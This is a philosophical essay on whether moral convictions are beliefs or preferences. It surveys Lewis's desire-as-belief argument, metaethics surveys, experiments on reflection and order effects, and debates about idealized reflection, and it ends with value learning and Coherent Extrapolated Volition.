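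Obert answers with the history of women's rights. He thinks the societies that ignored women's happiness didn't see why they should care about it, and weren't merely mistaken about what would make women happy. People changed this by saying that a great wrong was being done, not that they personally would prefer to treat women better. Someone who alleges a wrong has to defend the allegation, whereas someone who reports a preference can end the discussion there. This seems to be one of the more useful ways to tell beliefs from preferences, though it concerns the obligations people take on when they speak. Subhan could accept this distinction and add that we have good practical reasons to make one another justify some wants and not others.

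The second dialogue, *Is Morality Given?*, introduces the Space Cannibals, aliens who take oaths seriously but think killing is fun. No fact or argument could persuade them that murder is wrong, or that they should alter themselves to see it differently. Obert insists that they are mistaken. When Subhan asks at which step they went wrong, Obert can only guess that they have "a bad axiom". Subhan then asks whether humans could also have moral errors that no human could ever discover. Obert reluctantly supposes so.

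Obert's best argument is that if someone gave him a pill that made him prefer to commit murder, his preference would change, but murder would still be wrong. This argument concerns what the pill would change, whereas the story about Gandhi concerns whether he would take it. Obert infers that rightness can't consist in his preferences, because anyone who altered his mind could change them.

This shows that Obert doesn't use "right" to mean "whatever I happen to prefer", but not that the word refers to anything independent of human preferences. He might use it for what people like him actually care about, just as Lewis fixed his account of value to people as they are. The pill would then not change what is right. A paperclip maximizer could likewise say that a pill would change what it wanted without changing which act produces the most paperclips.

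### Lewis's result on desire and belief

Some philosophers hold that a moral conviction is a belief that brings a matching desire with it. Lewis examined a precise form of this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988). It applies to a person who has degrees of belief, called credences, and degrees of desire. In the simplest version, everything is either good or not good, degrees of desire run from 0 to 1, and whatever the person learns,

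desire for A = credence that A is good.

Suppose a woman wonders whether her town will build a bridge, and also whether building it would be good. On the kind of decision theory Lewis uses, how much she wants the bridge depends on how good she would expect things to be if the town built it. Learning that the town is building it therefore doesn't change the strength of her desire, because she has already worked it out on that supposition. But if her desire equals her credence both before and after she learns this, her credence that the bridge is good can't change either. Writing A for "the town builds the bridge", this means

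P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

The two propositions must be independent, so that learning that the town is building the bridge gives her no evidence about whether building it is good.

The two propositions can easily be independent at first, but some things she might learn would make them dependent. Suppose she gives each a probability of one half and treats them as independent, so that all four combinations are equally likely. A councillor she trusts completely tells her, "Either we're building the bridge or we're making a mistake." This means that A is true or A is good, which rules out only the possibility that A is neither.

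| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, but not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, though it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the bridge is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Her credence that it is good given that the town builds it is still 1/2, because the first two possibilities are still equally likely, so the two propositions are no longer independent. According to the equation, she should now want the bridge to degree 2/3, but according to decision theory she should want it to degree 1/2, since the councillor said nothing about how good the bridge would be if the town built it. Lewis concluded that desires can't match beliefs about goodness in this way. He took this to support Hume's view that desires and beliefs are distinct.

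Huw Price replied in 1989 that the equation used the wrong credence. The woman's desire for the bridge should equal her credence that it is good *on the supposition that the town builds it*. That credence was 1/2 before the councillor spoke and is still 1/2 afterwards, so the conflict disappears. Lewis answered in 1996 that the revised equation is consistent but no longer ties desires to changing beliefs about what is good. In his view, it means there is something every rational person must desire, whatever she believes. Price's version still seems a natural way to connect desires with beliefs about what is good, because people wondering how much to want something normally imagine that it has happened.

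Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, questioned whether "A is good" has to express the same proposition before and after the woman learns something. "It is raining here" expresses different propositions in different towns, and perhaps what "good" means similarly depends on the outlook of the person who uses it. Lewis's argument relies on comparing her credence in a single proposition at two times, so it would no longer apply. But this reply creates a problem for a realist, because a belief whose content changes with the believer's outlook doesn't seem to be about something stance-independent.

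Richard Bradley and Christian List revisited the argument in 2009 and denied that it vindicates Hume. One premise they question is that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. Everyday cases also cast doubt on this premise. Someone who badly wants to win a prize may no longer want it in the same sense once she has won, because she has nothing left to hope for. And if a person's beliefs about what is good can change, a theory that keeps the value of every fully described outcome fixed while she learns may already presuppose Hume's view.

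Lewis's result doesn't imply that preferences are less stable than beliefs, or that the conviction about slavery is a preference. That conviction might be a belief that reliably makes people want to end slavery without making the desire exactly as strong as their credence. The result also allows desires to match beliefs when someone is certain which things are good, because her credence in each case is 0 or 1 and the councillor's remark can't change it. So a person's desires might match her beliefs about goodness at the end of reflection. If Lewis's assumptions are right, the match can't be guaranteed at every earlier step.

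### Beliefs that evidence does not dislodge

Ordinary beliefs are supposed to yield to evidence. A man who finds a shop's door locked and its lights off should stop believing that the shop is open. So if stability meant surviving whatever happened, it would be a defect in most beliefs. We want a belief to survive if it is true and to give way if it isn't.

Prior probabilities, which a person has before considering a body of evidence, don't work like this. Evidence changes how likely she thinks something is, but she uses her prior to decide what the evidence supports. Suppose three people watch a coin land heads ten times in a row:

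- Ann was certain from the start that the coin was fair. She still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss.
- Ben started with no idea how biased the coin might be and treated every degree of bias as equally likely. He now gives heads 11/12.
- Carl thinks that luck evens out, and he uses Ben's formula with heads and tails swapped. He gives heads 1/12.

If the next toss is also heads, Carl will become even more confident of tails. If someone points out that his method has worked badly so far, he can reply that it is therefore due for a success. Before each toss, each of the three expects their own probabilities to be more accurate than the others'. None of them has contradicted themselves, and each could go on like this forever. In this respect they are as stable as Caligula, but nobody would infer that how the coin lands is a matter of preference. Stability therefore doesn't separate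 beliefs from preferences, since some beliefs are as fixed as any aim, and most beliefs ought not to be that fixed.

One important difference between priors and aims is that shared evidence tends to reduce disagreement between people with different priors. Suppose Dora begins as if she had already seen eight heads and two tails, and Ed as if he had seen two heads and eight tails. Dora initially gives heads a probability of 0.8, and Ed gives it 0.2. After a thousand tosses, of which 600 are heads, Dora's figure is 0.602 and Ed's is 0.596. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such convergence is practically certain as long as people agree about which courses of events have no chance of happening. Because Ann ruled out a biased coin in advance, she doesn't move towards Ben. There is no comparable theorem for aims. Caligula and his victims can watch the same events indefinitely,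 and may come to make identical predictions while still wanting opposite things.

### Why an attitude is stable

A defender of the proposal could say that what matters is why an attitude is stable. People have kept the belief that the earth is round because observations of ships, eclipses and satellites continued to support it, and they would have dropped it if the observations had pointed the other way. A liking for vanilla lasts because nothing counts against it. On this version of the proposal, an attitude's stability is informative only if the attitude could have been overturned and was not.

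This is an improvement. It explains why a taste surviving reflection isn't impressive, and why Carl's confidence in his method isn't either. It also fits the evidence reading.

But the refined proposal seems to separate attitudes that depend on other attitudes from basic ones. Beliefs and preferences can each be of either sort, so it doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. The young woman who wanted to be a doctor put her desire at risk when she pictured a doctor's ordinary week. If she still wants to be one, her desire has passed a serious test, but that doesn't make it a belief. Carl never puts his view that luck evens out at risk, and it is a belief all the same.

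Moral convictions usually contain both beliefs and preferences. In an example from the same forum thread, a man tells his friend to stop shooting at a barrel because it is wrong. He thinks there is a child inside. The friend says the barrel is empty, and the man looks, sees that his friend is right, and apologizes. Observation has overturned his moral judgement. A critic in the thread objects that the test assumed that shooting a child is wrong. The reply is that scientific tests make assumptions too, such as that the apparatus exists and the experiment isn't a hallucination.

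The reply is partly right, because if scientists may assume some facts to test others, it is unreasonable to demand a moral test that assumes no moral claims. But scientists can often test an assumption separately, for instance by checking one instrument against another that works on different principles. People can test "shooting a child is wrong" against their other moral judgements, as in reflective equilibrium. With a more basic claim, such as "suffering matters", they may have nothing to test it against that doesn't already depend on it.

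In *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan offers an explanation of why such basic convictions last. He says love is so plainly a product of natural selection that it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also good independently of human nature. Obert suggests that we were lucky enough to evolve in harmony with morality, but concedes that this isn't very plausible. A better reply might be that natural selection also shaped our ability to judge distances, which we trust. But judging distances correctly plainly helped our ancestors, and it is less clear that getting morality right did.

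So the refined proposal can't classify the conviction about slavery by itself. To apply it, we would need to know whether the arguments the conviction has survived could have exposed a moral mistake, if there was one. Someone who thinks they could have is already treating the conviction as a belief rather than a preference.

### How people classify moral claims

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley studied how ordinary people distinguish beliefs from preferences. They asked participants to rate on a six-point scale how far they agreed with statements about science, ethics, social conventions and taste, and to say whether each statement was true, false or a matter of opinion. Participants then learned that someone else had disagreed with them. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that they themselves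 might be mistaken, or something else.

Goodwin and Darley counted a response as more objectivist if the participant treated the statement as true or false and thought that somebody had to be mistaken when people disagreed about it. On this measure, participants treated ethical statements as nearly as objective as scientific ones and much more objective than conventions or tastes. They were also more objectivist about the ethical statements they held most strongly. But they treated some ethical statements as much more objective than others, such as those about robbery compared with those about abortion. Hopster reports that a later study by Wright and colleagues also found this difference between robbery and abortion.

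In another paper, published in 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that people tended to treat an ethical claim as more objective if they thought most others shared it, and to treat the wrongness of bad acts as more objective than the goodness of good ones. These findings complicate attempts to infer the nature of moral judgement from how people classify it. Someone who calls a claim objective because nearly everyone accepts it may be using agreement as evidence of objectivity, or she may not have distinguished the two.

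Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues (2013) described two characters who disagreed and asked adults and children aged five to ten whether only one character could be right. Both age groups were most likely to say yes when the disagreement was about facts, less likely when it was about religion, and least likely when it was about preferences. So children seem to notice early that some attitudes aren't clearly factual beliefs or preferences. In a 2017 study of moral disagreements by Heiphetz and Liane Young, children aged four to six were more likely than adults to say that only one side could be right, and both groups said so more often when the moral belief was widely shared.

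The doubt raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia about whether such studies test belief in stance-independence applies to these answers. A simpler problem is that a participant who says neither side need be mistaken may be imagining that the two sides have different cases in mind. Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020, partly from people's own explanations of their answers, that participants often misunderstand what researchers mean to ask.

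Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright tried to avoid these problems in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020) by explaining the main positions to participants, checking their understanding and measuring their views in several ways. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that what is right depends both on their own moral beliefs and on those of their culture. This is nearly the opposite of what the 2008 study seemed to show. Pölzler and Wright's methods are better suited to measuring belief in stance-independence, though explaining philosophical positions to people may change what they think, and participants who pass such checks may not be typical.

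Even a perfect survey would show only what people think about morality, and they could be wrong, as people were when they classed whales as fish. But the surveys are evidence against the idea that everyone already sorts attitudes into beliefs and preferences and puts morality firmly on one side.

The table applies the main tests to six attitudes. The answers for Caligula are the ones he would give from his own outlook.

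| Attitude | Mistaken if the facts are otherwise? | Is "I'm glad I have it" a joke, as with spinach? | Should disagreement among equals weaken it? | Would it survive reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a shop is open | Yes | No | Yes | If the shop is open and the evidence isn't misleading |
| Carl's belief that luck evens out | Yes | No | Yes, though not by Carl's own method | It could, indefinitely |
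| Liking for vanilla | No | Yes | No | Usually |
| Opinion that rhubarb is delicious | Disputed | Yes | Not on the ordinary view | Usually |
| Conviction that slavery is wrong | Disputed | No | Disputed | Very probably, for most people |
| Caligula's devotion to suffering | No | No | No | Yes, by stipulation |

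## Different ways of reflecting and their different results

Whether an attitude survives reflection depends partly on how its holder reflects. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone asking a man called Bob how to fairly punish a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. Once Bob has forgotten the question, they ask about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and he says five years. He gives both answers again later, so his judgements are stable in the sense that he returns to them whenever someone asks.

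If Bob then sees both answers together, he might say that poor people deserve harsher sentences and keep both answers. Alexander thinks Bob would more likely admit to prejudice and give the larger theft the longer sentence. Consistency alone doesn't require this, because the two sentences conflict only if Bob also thinks that larger thefts deserve longer sentences. Even then, he could either raise the manager's sentence to eleven years or cut the homeless man's to four. If he made sentences proportional to the sum stolen, the manager would get 10,000 years if Bob kept the homeless man's sentence at ten years, and the homeless man would get less than two days if Bob kept the manager's at five years.

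Alexander suggests that Bob should let the tendency he endorses more strongly correct the other. Bob probably cares more about fairness than about his gut reaction to homeless thieves, so he will change the numbers. But the result then depends on how strongly he endorses each tendency. Alexander suspects that people endorse consistency partly because it is socially useful, since a police chief who openly let his friends off would soon lose his job.

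Some of Alexander's readers propose other ways to reflect. One points out that people may picture the homeless man with a gun and the manager with a spreadsheet. If Bob did, his answers may express a reasonable view about violence, and he should ask for more detail before changing them. Another suggests also requiring Bob's judgements to match those of a copy of Bob who heard the cases in a different order, a stricter test that professional philosophers often fail.

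### Experiments on order and reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In a second, he saves them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In a third, he uses a lever to drop the victim in front of the boxcar. Each participant saw the first scenario and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

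Participants also chose between programmes for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. The first programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the second has a one in four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. The outcomes are the same in both descriptions, but people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

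Half of the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction, variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Reflection did not reduce the effects of order or wording, which were as large for philosophers as for everyone else. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were just as affected, and so were participants who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. This last result suggests that people are poor judges of whether their own views are stable.

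Fifteen seconds is far short of full and careful reflection, and a philosopher who worked on the boxcar cases for a year might reach the same view whichever she met first. But an earlier study gives some reason to doubt this. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge it morally equivalent to the sidetrack case. Among philosophers, the order also affected whether they later accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. If a philosopher then used the doctrine to decide new cases, reflective equilibrium would spread the order's influence to her other judgments instead of removing it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative, because order affected whether people accepted some principles but not others, and the pattern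 was different for non-philosophers.

Some philosophers reply to experiments like these that only carefully considered judgements matter. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought*, call this the reflection defence. They ran five studies with more than 1,800 participants and found that people primed to reflect carefully made the same judgements about philosophical cases as people who were not. This is compatible with the results on order, because reflection may leave the average answer unchanged while any one person's answer still depends on which case she saw first. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, since the reflection may have supported it or may have been too brief to change it.

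When people change their answers, they don't always change the one a theorist expects. Suppose a company chairman adopts a plan to raise profits, and the plan also affects the environment. People are more willing to say he knew about this effect if it was harmful than if it was helpful. This difference persists when experimenters present the two cases together, and even when they explain it to participants. Some theorists think people are wrong about the harmful case, but participants who change their minds tend to change their answer about the helpful one.

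The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has concluded on more general grounds that reflecting on one's own beliefs doesn't make them more reliable. Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020), in *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection*, reply that philosophers should understand reflection more broadly, to include slow, deliberate reasoning, working memory and memory for past events. In this sense, Bob reflects just by remembering the sentence he gave last week. That would help him notice the conflict, though he would still have to decide which sentence to change.

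### Defending the opposite view

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) whether people would notice if someone reversed their stated moral opinions. They asked 160 volunteers to rate how far they agreed with moral statements on a clipboard. The statements concerned either general principles or issues then in the news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. When a participant turned the page, a patch of paper came off it and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different wording underneath. Two of the statements now meant the opposite, but the participant's ratings were still there. The experimenters then asked participants to explain their answers.

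Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. So defending an opinion well is weak evidence that someone would keep it. She may still have settled moral views. The volunteers had little at stake and no reason to suspect a trick, and nearly everyone would notice if a survey recorded them as supporting slavery.

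Hall, Johansson and colleagues had earlier played a similar trick on supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters then secretly gave them the one they had rejected to sample while they explained their choice. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing moral views with tastes, and people seem able to lose track of both. But the percentages aren't comparable, because one experiment swapped a jam and the other swapped a sentence. A direct test of the classifier reading would need the same people to reflect on a moral conviction and a taste under the same conditions, and none of the experiments described here does that.

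### Choices that break a rule

Economists and psychologists have studied reflection more directly with choices between gambles, because there they can say exactly which rule a person has broken. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and each option pays as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
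| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because D has nearly the same chance of winning and a much larger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we ignore them, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Leonard Savage's independence axiom requires people to ignore them, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

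Savage himself made the forbidden pair of choices when he first met a problem like this. After thinking about it in terms of tickets, he decided that his second choice had been wrong. His position was much like Bob's, because changing his first choice instead would have satisfied the axiom equally well.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), gave a few dozen students problems of this kind, along with written arguments for and against the axiom. Most students who had broken the axiom still broke it after reading the arguments. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked participants which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. Most wanted to follow the standard rules, and far fewer chose the opposite rules. When participants saw that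 their choices had broken a rule they had picked, many revised the choices, which was more common than giving up the rule.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball also found that people move towards the axioms. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), they asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, pointed out inconsistencies in steps simple enough to seem obvious, and let the students reconsider. The revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the axioms, with an exception related to regret.

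The way each team had people reconsider their choices probably explains part of the difference between these results. Slovic and Tversky's students read arguments both for and against the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed themselves to the rules, so they could easily see a violation as their own mistake. Benjamin and colleagues divided the problem into steps, which favours the axioms because a person who sees the choices one step at a time has little reason to consider how certain A is. A defender of Allais could object that this certainty is what matters and that the steps hide it.

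### Whether consistency is worth its price

A realist can say that inconsistent moral judgements are a sign of error, since they can't all be true. It is harder for someone who thinks that nothing has value independently of our attitudes to explain why Bob should care. Carlsmith, who leans towards such a view, illustrates the problem with three claims:

- If a child is drowning close by, it is wrong to leave her in the water to keep an expensive suit dry.
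- It is all right to spend money on such a suit when the same sum could save a child far away.
- Morally, nothing important separates the two choices.

Each of these intuitions is plausible, but they can't all be true. Philosophers usually respond by looking for simple principles that fit most of their intuitions and rejecting the ones that don't fit. Scientists similarly draw a smooth curve through scattered measurements, because the curve is probably closer to the truth. But if there is no independent truth about value, it isn't clear why we should prefer a simple outlook to one with an exception for suits.

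Carlsmith thinks literal inconsistency is a special case. Nobody can both buy the suit and not buy it, so nobody can follow a policy that requires both. Even a person who says she doesn't mind being inconsistent can't do both. But many of the conflicts that reflection removes aren't of this kind. Bob, for example, could go on handing out his two sentences for the rest of his career.

The same goes for preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. The traditional objection is that a trader could take advantage of her. If she has an apple, she will pay a little each time to swap it for a pear, the pear for an orange, and the orange for her original apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and less money.

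Carlsmith used to find this argument more convincing than he does now. The woman could notice what was happening and refuse to trade, and such traders are rare. Making her preferences consistent would also require her to give up one that she really has. If she starts to prefer apples to pears, her order is apples, oranges, pears. She could instead reverse her preference between apples and oranges, which puts oranges first, or between oranges and pears, which puts pears first. Any of these changes would protect her from the trader equally well, so the argument gives her no reason to choose one over the others.

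Philosophers treat consistency as a condition that every outlook must meet, and Carlsmith doubts that a person's taste for consistency could give it that role. If consistency is only one of her preferences, she should weigh it against the others. She might well care more about pears, and she is even more likely to care more about saving a drowning child.

### Why anyone should idealize

Enoch raised a similar question about reflection in general in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If we want to know the time, we ask someone with good eyesight who is standing near the clock, because she is more likely to get it right. A realist about value can recommend calm and well-informed judges for the same reason. But a philosopher who holds that things are valuable because we value them can't say that ideal conditions help us detect a value that was already there. Enoch suspects that such philosophers idealize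 only because their theories would otherwise have absurd results, such as that Railton's dehydrated traveller ought to drink milk.

The philosopher could answer that his theory respects people's ordinary trust in their better-informed selves. But people may have this trust precisely because they think questions about value have correct answers. If so, his theory relies on the trust without the realist belief that made it reasonable.

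Sobel gave a better reply in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). The attitudes that make an option good for someone should be attitudes to that option, not to something she has confused with it. For example, a woman might long to move to a seaside town because she imagines warm evenings on the beach and has never heard of the fog. She doesn't exactly long to live in that town. Information matters because it makes her attitude about the actual town, and a subjectivist can say this without supposing that the town has any value apart from how she would feel about it.

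Sobel's reply seems right, but it justifies only part of what most procedures include. Carlsmith describes a man who devotes himself to the happiness of his puppy, which is really an unconscious robot. The reply explains why the man's attitude needs correcting. Carlsmith also describes a woman who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. She may know everything about the colleague, so a procedure that removes her malice needs some other justification. So do procedures that make people calmer, more mature or more consistent.

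In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati doubts that any one person could be fully informed about all the lives she might lead. To know what a life is like, a person must see it as someone living it would, and how that person sees it depends on her temperament and concerns. A shy person and a reckless one, for example, will notice different things about the same party. Someone who could appreciate every possible life equally well would need a personality unlike any the original person could have, and it isn't obvious why the wishes of someone so different should settle what is good for the original person.

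A person comparing possible lives could try them one after another, but her memories of one would affect her experience of the next. Sobel made this point in 1994 with the example of an Amish life, which partly consists in not having known the alternatives. Someone who arrives after a career in the city can't find out what that is like. If she forgot the city while she was Amish, she could perhaps recover all her memories at the end and compare the lives. But her verdict might then depend on which life she had lived last, or on how she coped with the shock of suddenly remembering many incompatible lives.

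### Many eligible procedures

Carlsmith's own doubts begin with the number of procedures that seem equally good. He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or mistakes in reasoning. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether reading it should be part of her reflection. Before reading it, she would consider it brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had helped her see the truth. Excluding any influence that could have convinced her of anything, as a hypnotist could, would not solve the problem. She would also have to give up her love of her home town, since she would have come to love another town if she had grown up there, and the novel would still be allowed, because only its particular contents have this effect.

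Even if we agree that a person should learn everything, a human brain couldn't hold it all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that perform some computation. It can explain only that the result is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. His enlarged self says this would be a terrible mistake, and he has no obvious way to tell whether it has seen something important or just become an alien.

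In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes the reflection procedure he would like best. He would live somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser. He could talk to simulated philosophers, experience life as someone of another sex or class, and run experiments on copies of himself. For instance, one copy might read Derek Parfit before discovering a certain blog and another might read him afterwards, so that Gloor could see how much the order mattered. At the end, he or a copy he trusted would tell the adviser exactly what he valued.

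He would have to make many decisions before he began. Years alone might make him lonely, but any companions he chose would influence him. In the mansion, the outside world is paused, so nobody needs his help. Gloor thinks this could matter more than it seems, because people often become committed to a cause when they feel that something terrible is happening and time is short. A person who reflected in perfect safety might come to care more about designing a utopia than about relieving suffering. The adviser would have to choose how to word its answers, and Gloor doubts that it could be completely neutral.

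Reflection also carries cruder risks. A person might enter a simulation to find out how pleasure compares with other goods and still be there centuries later. Or there might be a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up everything else they value. To them, this could feel like discovering a moral truth about sweets. People who haven't tasted it will want to exclude tasting it as a way of reflecting, but those who have will disagree, and they have information that the others lack.

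One could try to choose the procedure on neutral grounds, for instance by using the standards of reasoning that work best in physics and mathematics. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because these have turned out to be more accurate, but Carlsmith asks why the same preference should apply to a subject in which, on this view, there is nothing to be accurate about. Other features of a procedure depend more openly on value judgments. Someone who designs a procedure to give people more empathy, or to ask them when they are calm rather than angry, thinks that empathy and calm are improvements.

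### Which procedure chooses the procedure

Reflecting on which procedure to use starts a regress. Suppose a woman's values are whatever she would have after procedure P₁, and she chose P₁ by procedure P₂, perhaps by discussing it with friends for a week. Someone else might have discussed it for a year, so she needs a reason for using P₂. If she finds that reason by procedure P₃, she needs a reason for using P₃ too. If she were trying to find out about something independent of her reflection, this would be a minor problem, since she could stop once her methods were reliable enough. It is more serious here because the procedure is supposed to make its result correct.

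She can't solve this problem by requiring that the people P₁ produces approve of P₁. A person who has become an egoist by reading the novel will probably recommend it, because she is glad to be an egoist. The person who ate the sweet will recommend the sweet. These procedures win approval from the people they produce as easily as reflection did in the toy model, where the people at both end points were content with where it had taken them.

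She could instead stop the regress at her present standards, so that P₁ is right for her because she now endorses it. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to humanity as a whole when he writes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". An advantage of this answer is that the result has some connection to what she already cares about. A procedure that she would endorse only after using it may not have that connection. Carlsmith finds three problems with this answer.

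Her present standards may conflict or be incomplete. She may want to listen to critics and also to protect her deepest commitments, but have no view about what to do when critics attack those commitments. Her answer might depend on her mood or on what she read last. Telling her to resolve the conflict in the way she thinks best wouldn't help, because she has no settled view about which way is best.

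Another problem is that the answer lets her attitudes about reflection override all her other attitudes. Suppose she wants her colleague to suffer but wants not to want this. Both desires are hers, and the first may be stronger, so we need a reason to give the second priority. Most of us are glad when someone gets rid of malice, but that is because we disapprove of malice. We would be less pleased if a kind man used the same rule to get rid of his kindness because he thought it was for weaklings.

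She could also be mistaken about how to reflect. Some people would choose a procedure that shielded their present opinions from all further evidence. If endorsing it now made it the right procedure, nobody could say they had chosen badly. The woman may also want to reconsider P₁ if she learns that it would end her love for her children. She would then be using one of her other values to judge the procedure, which she couldn't do if the procedure's results were final.

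Another answer is to rely only on conclusions that many procedures share. Carlsmith thinks there may be many such conclusions. Some of his possible idealized selves might prefer the mirrors and some the puppies, but he doubts that many of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of them would regard torturing cats as a mistake, he can treat it as a mistake without knowing which of them to trust. He compares this to the word "bald", which clearly applies to some people although nobody can say exactly how many hairs it allows.

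This answer helps Bob only in part. In most of the ways he might revise his sentences, the manager gets more time than the homeless man, so Bob can be fairly confident that the manager should get more. But the revisions disagree on how many years either man should get. They all agree on who should get more only if we leave out the Bob who reflects and concludes that the poor deserve worse. We could leave him out on the grounds that his reflection was biased, but that is a moral judgement, and we would have to make it before checking whether the revisions agree.

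The procedures that agree would also have to go far enough. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years. He can always describe a more thorough procedure, and it might change the result. Nobody knows whether more thinking would eventually stop making a difference.

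### Treating the choice as one's own

Carlsmith's preferred answer is that no procedure has authority over a person unless she gives it some. Facts about what she would want after reading the novel, or after a thousand years of thought, are like advice from many advisers, which she can take seriously or not. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was upset to think that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self. Even if he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it.

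Deciding to trust a procedure ends the regress, because the person isn't claiming that a further procedure would approve. This fits Carlsmith's comparison of his view with existentialism, on which people make themselves who they are by choosing. But it weakens the idea that reflection reveals what someone really values, since she has decided part of the result along the way. A slaveholder also has the same freedom. He could listen only to advisers who defend slavery, and on this view he need not have made any mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith could still oppose him, as he would the men in the alley, but not on the grounds that the slaveholder had reflected incorrectly.

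Gloor agrees with much of this and considers how someone might choose between values. He distinguishes two strategies, with many degrees between them. An open-minded person tries to learn as much as possible before committing to anything, while a conservative one protects the convictions she already has and works out the rest. Gloor advises most people to avoid both extremes. Someone completely conservative has nothing left to learn. Someone completely open may never reach a conclusion, because information alone may not make any option stand out, and she could wait forever for a feeling of certainty.

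There is an argument that everyone should be as open-minded as possible. If different procedures would lead a person to the same values, she has a lot to gain by following one, and if they wouldn't, no result is better than any other, so she has nothing to lose. Gloor thinks this works only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone who already cares deeply about preventing suffering could lose that concern in the mansion, which would be a real loss by her current values. He compares her to an athlete who wants a marathon runner's kind of fitness. The athlete knows that sprinters are fit too and that the idea of fitness doesn't favour marathon runners over them, but this gives her no reason to stop training for marathons.

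So Gloor's advice depends on the person. She has reason to leave a question to later reflection if she has tried and failed to form an opinion, or if she suspects that science and philosophy will change how people think about it. She has reason to form a conviction now if she understands the alternatives well enough to state them as their defenders would, or if she doesn't trust herself to keep something important through a long and strange process. She may do both, for instance by deciding that she wants to help others while leaving open whether it is good to create new people. If she never settles some questions, and different runs of the procedure would settle them differently, Gloor calls her values under-defined. He sees nothing wrong with that as long as she knowingly accepted the possibility.

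A commenter on Gloor's essay doesn't see how he could form convictions even if he wanted to. He might hear a persuasive argument tomorrow against whatever he decided today, and he could protect his decision only by refusing to listen, which seems dangerous. Gloor answers that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, together with a sense that the matter is important. A person with convictions can still listen to arguments, and she will occasionally change her mind after being confident that she wouldn't.

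## Reflective endorsement as a target for value learning

A person who can't decide how to reflect may leave the question open for years, but someone building an AI to act on human values has to settle more of it in advance, because the AI needs a way to work out what those values are. In value learning, the AI infers them from evidence about people instead of having programmers write them down. The most obvious evidence is what people choose. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for going beyond choices, and it suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish after idealized reflection, where those wishes agree.

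### Why not just use people's choices

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him much, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Sobel's defence of idealization fits this case well, because Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along.

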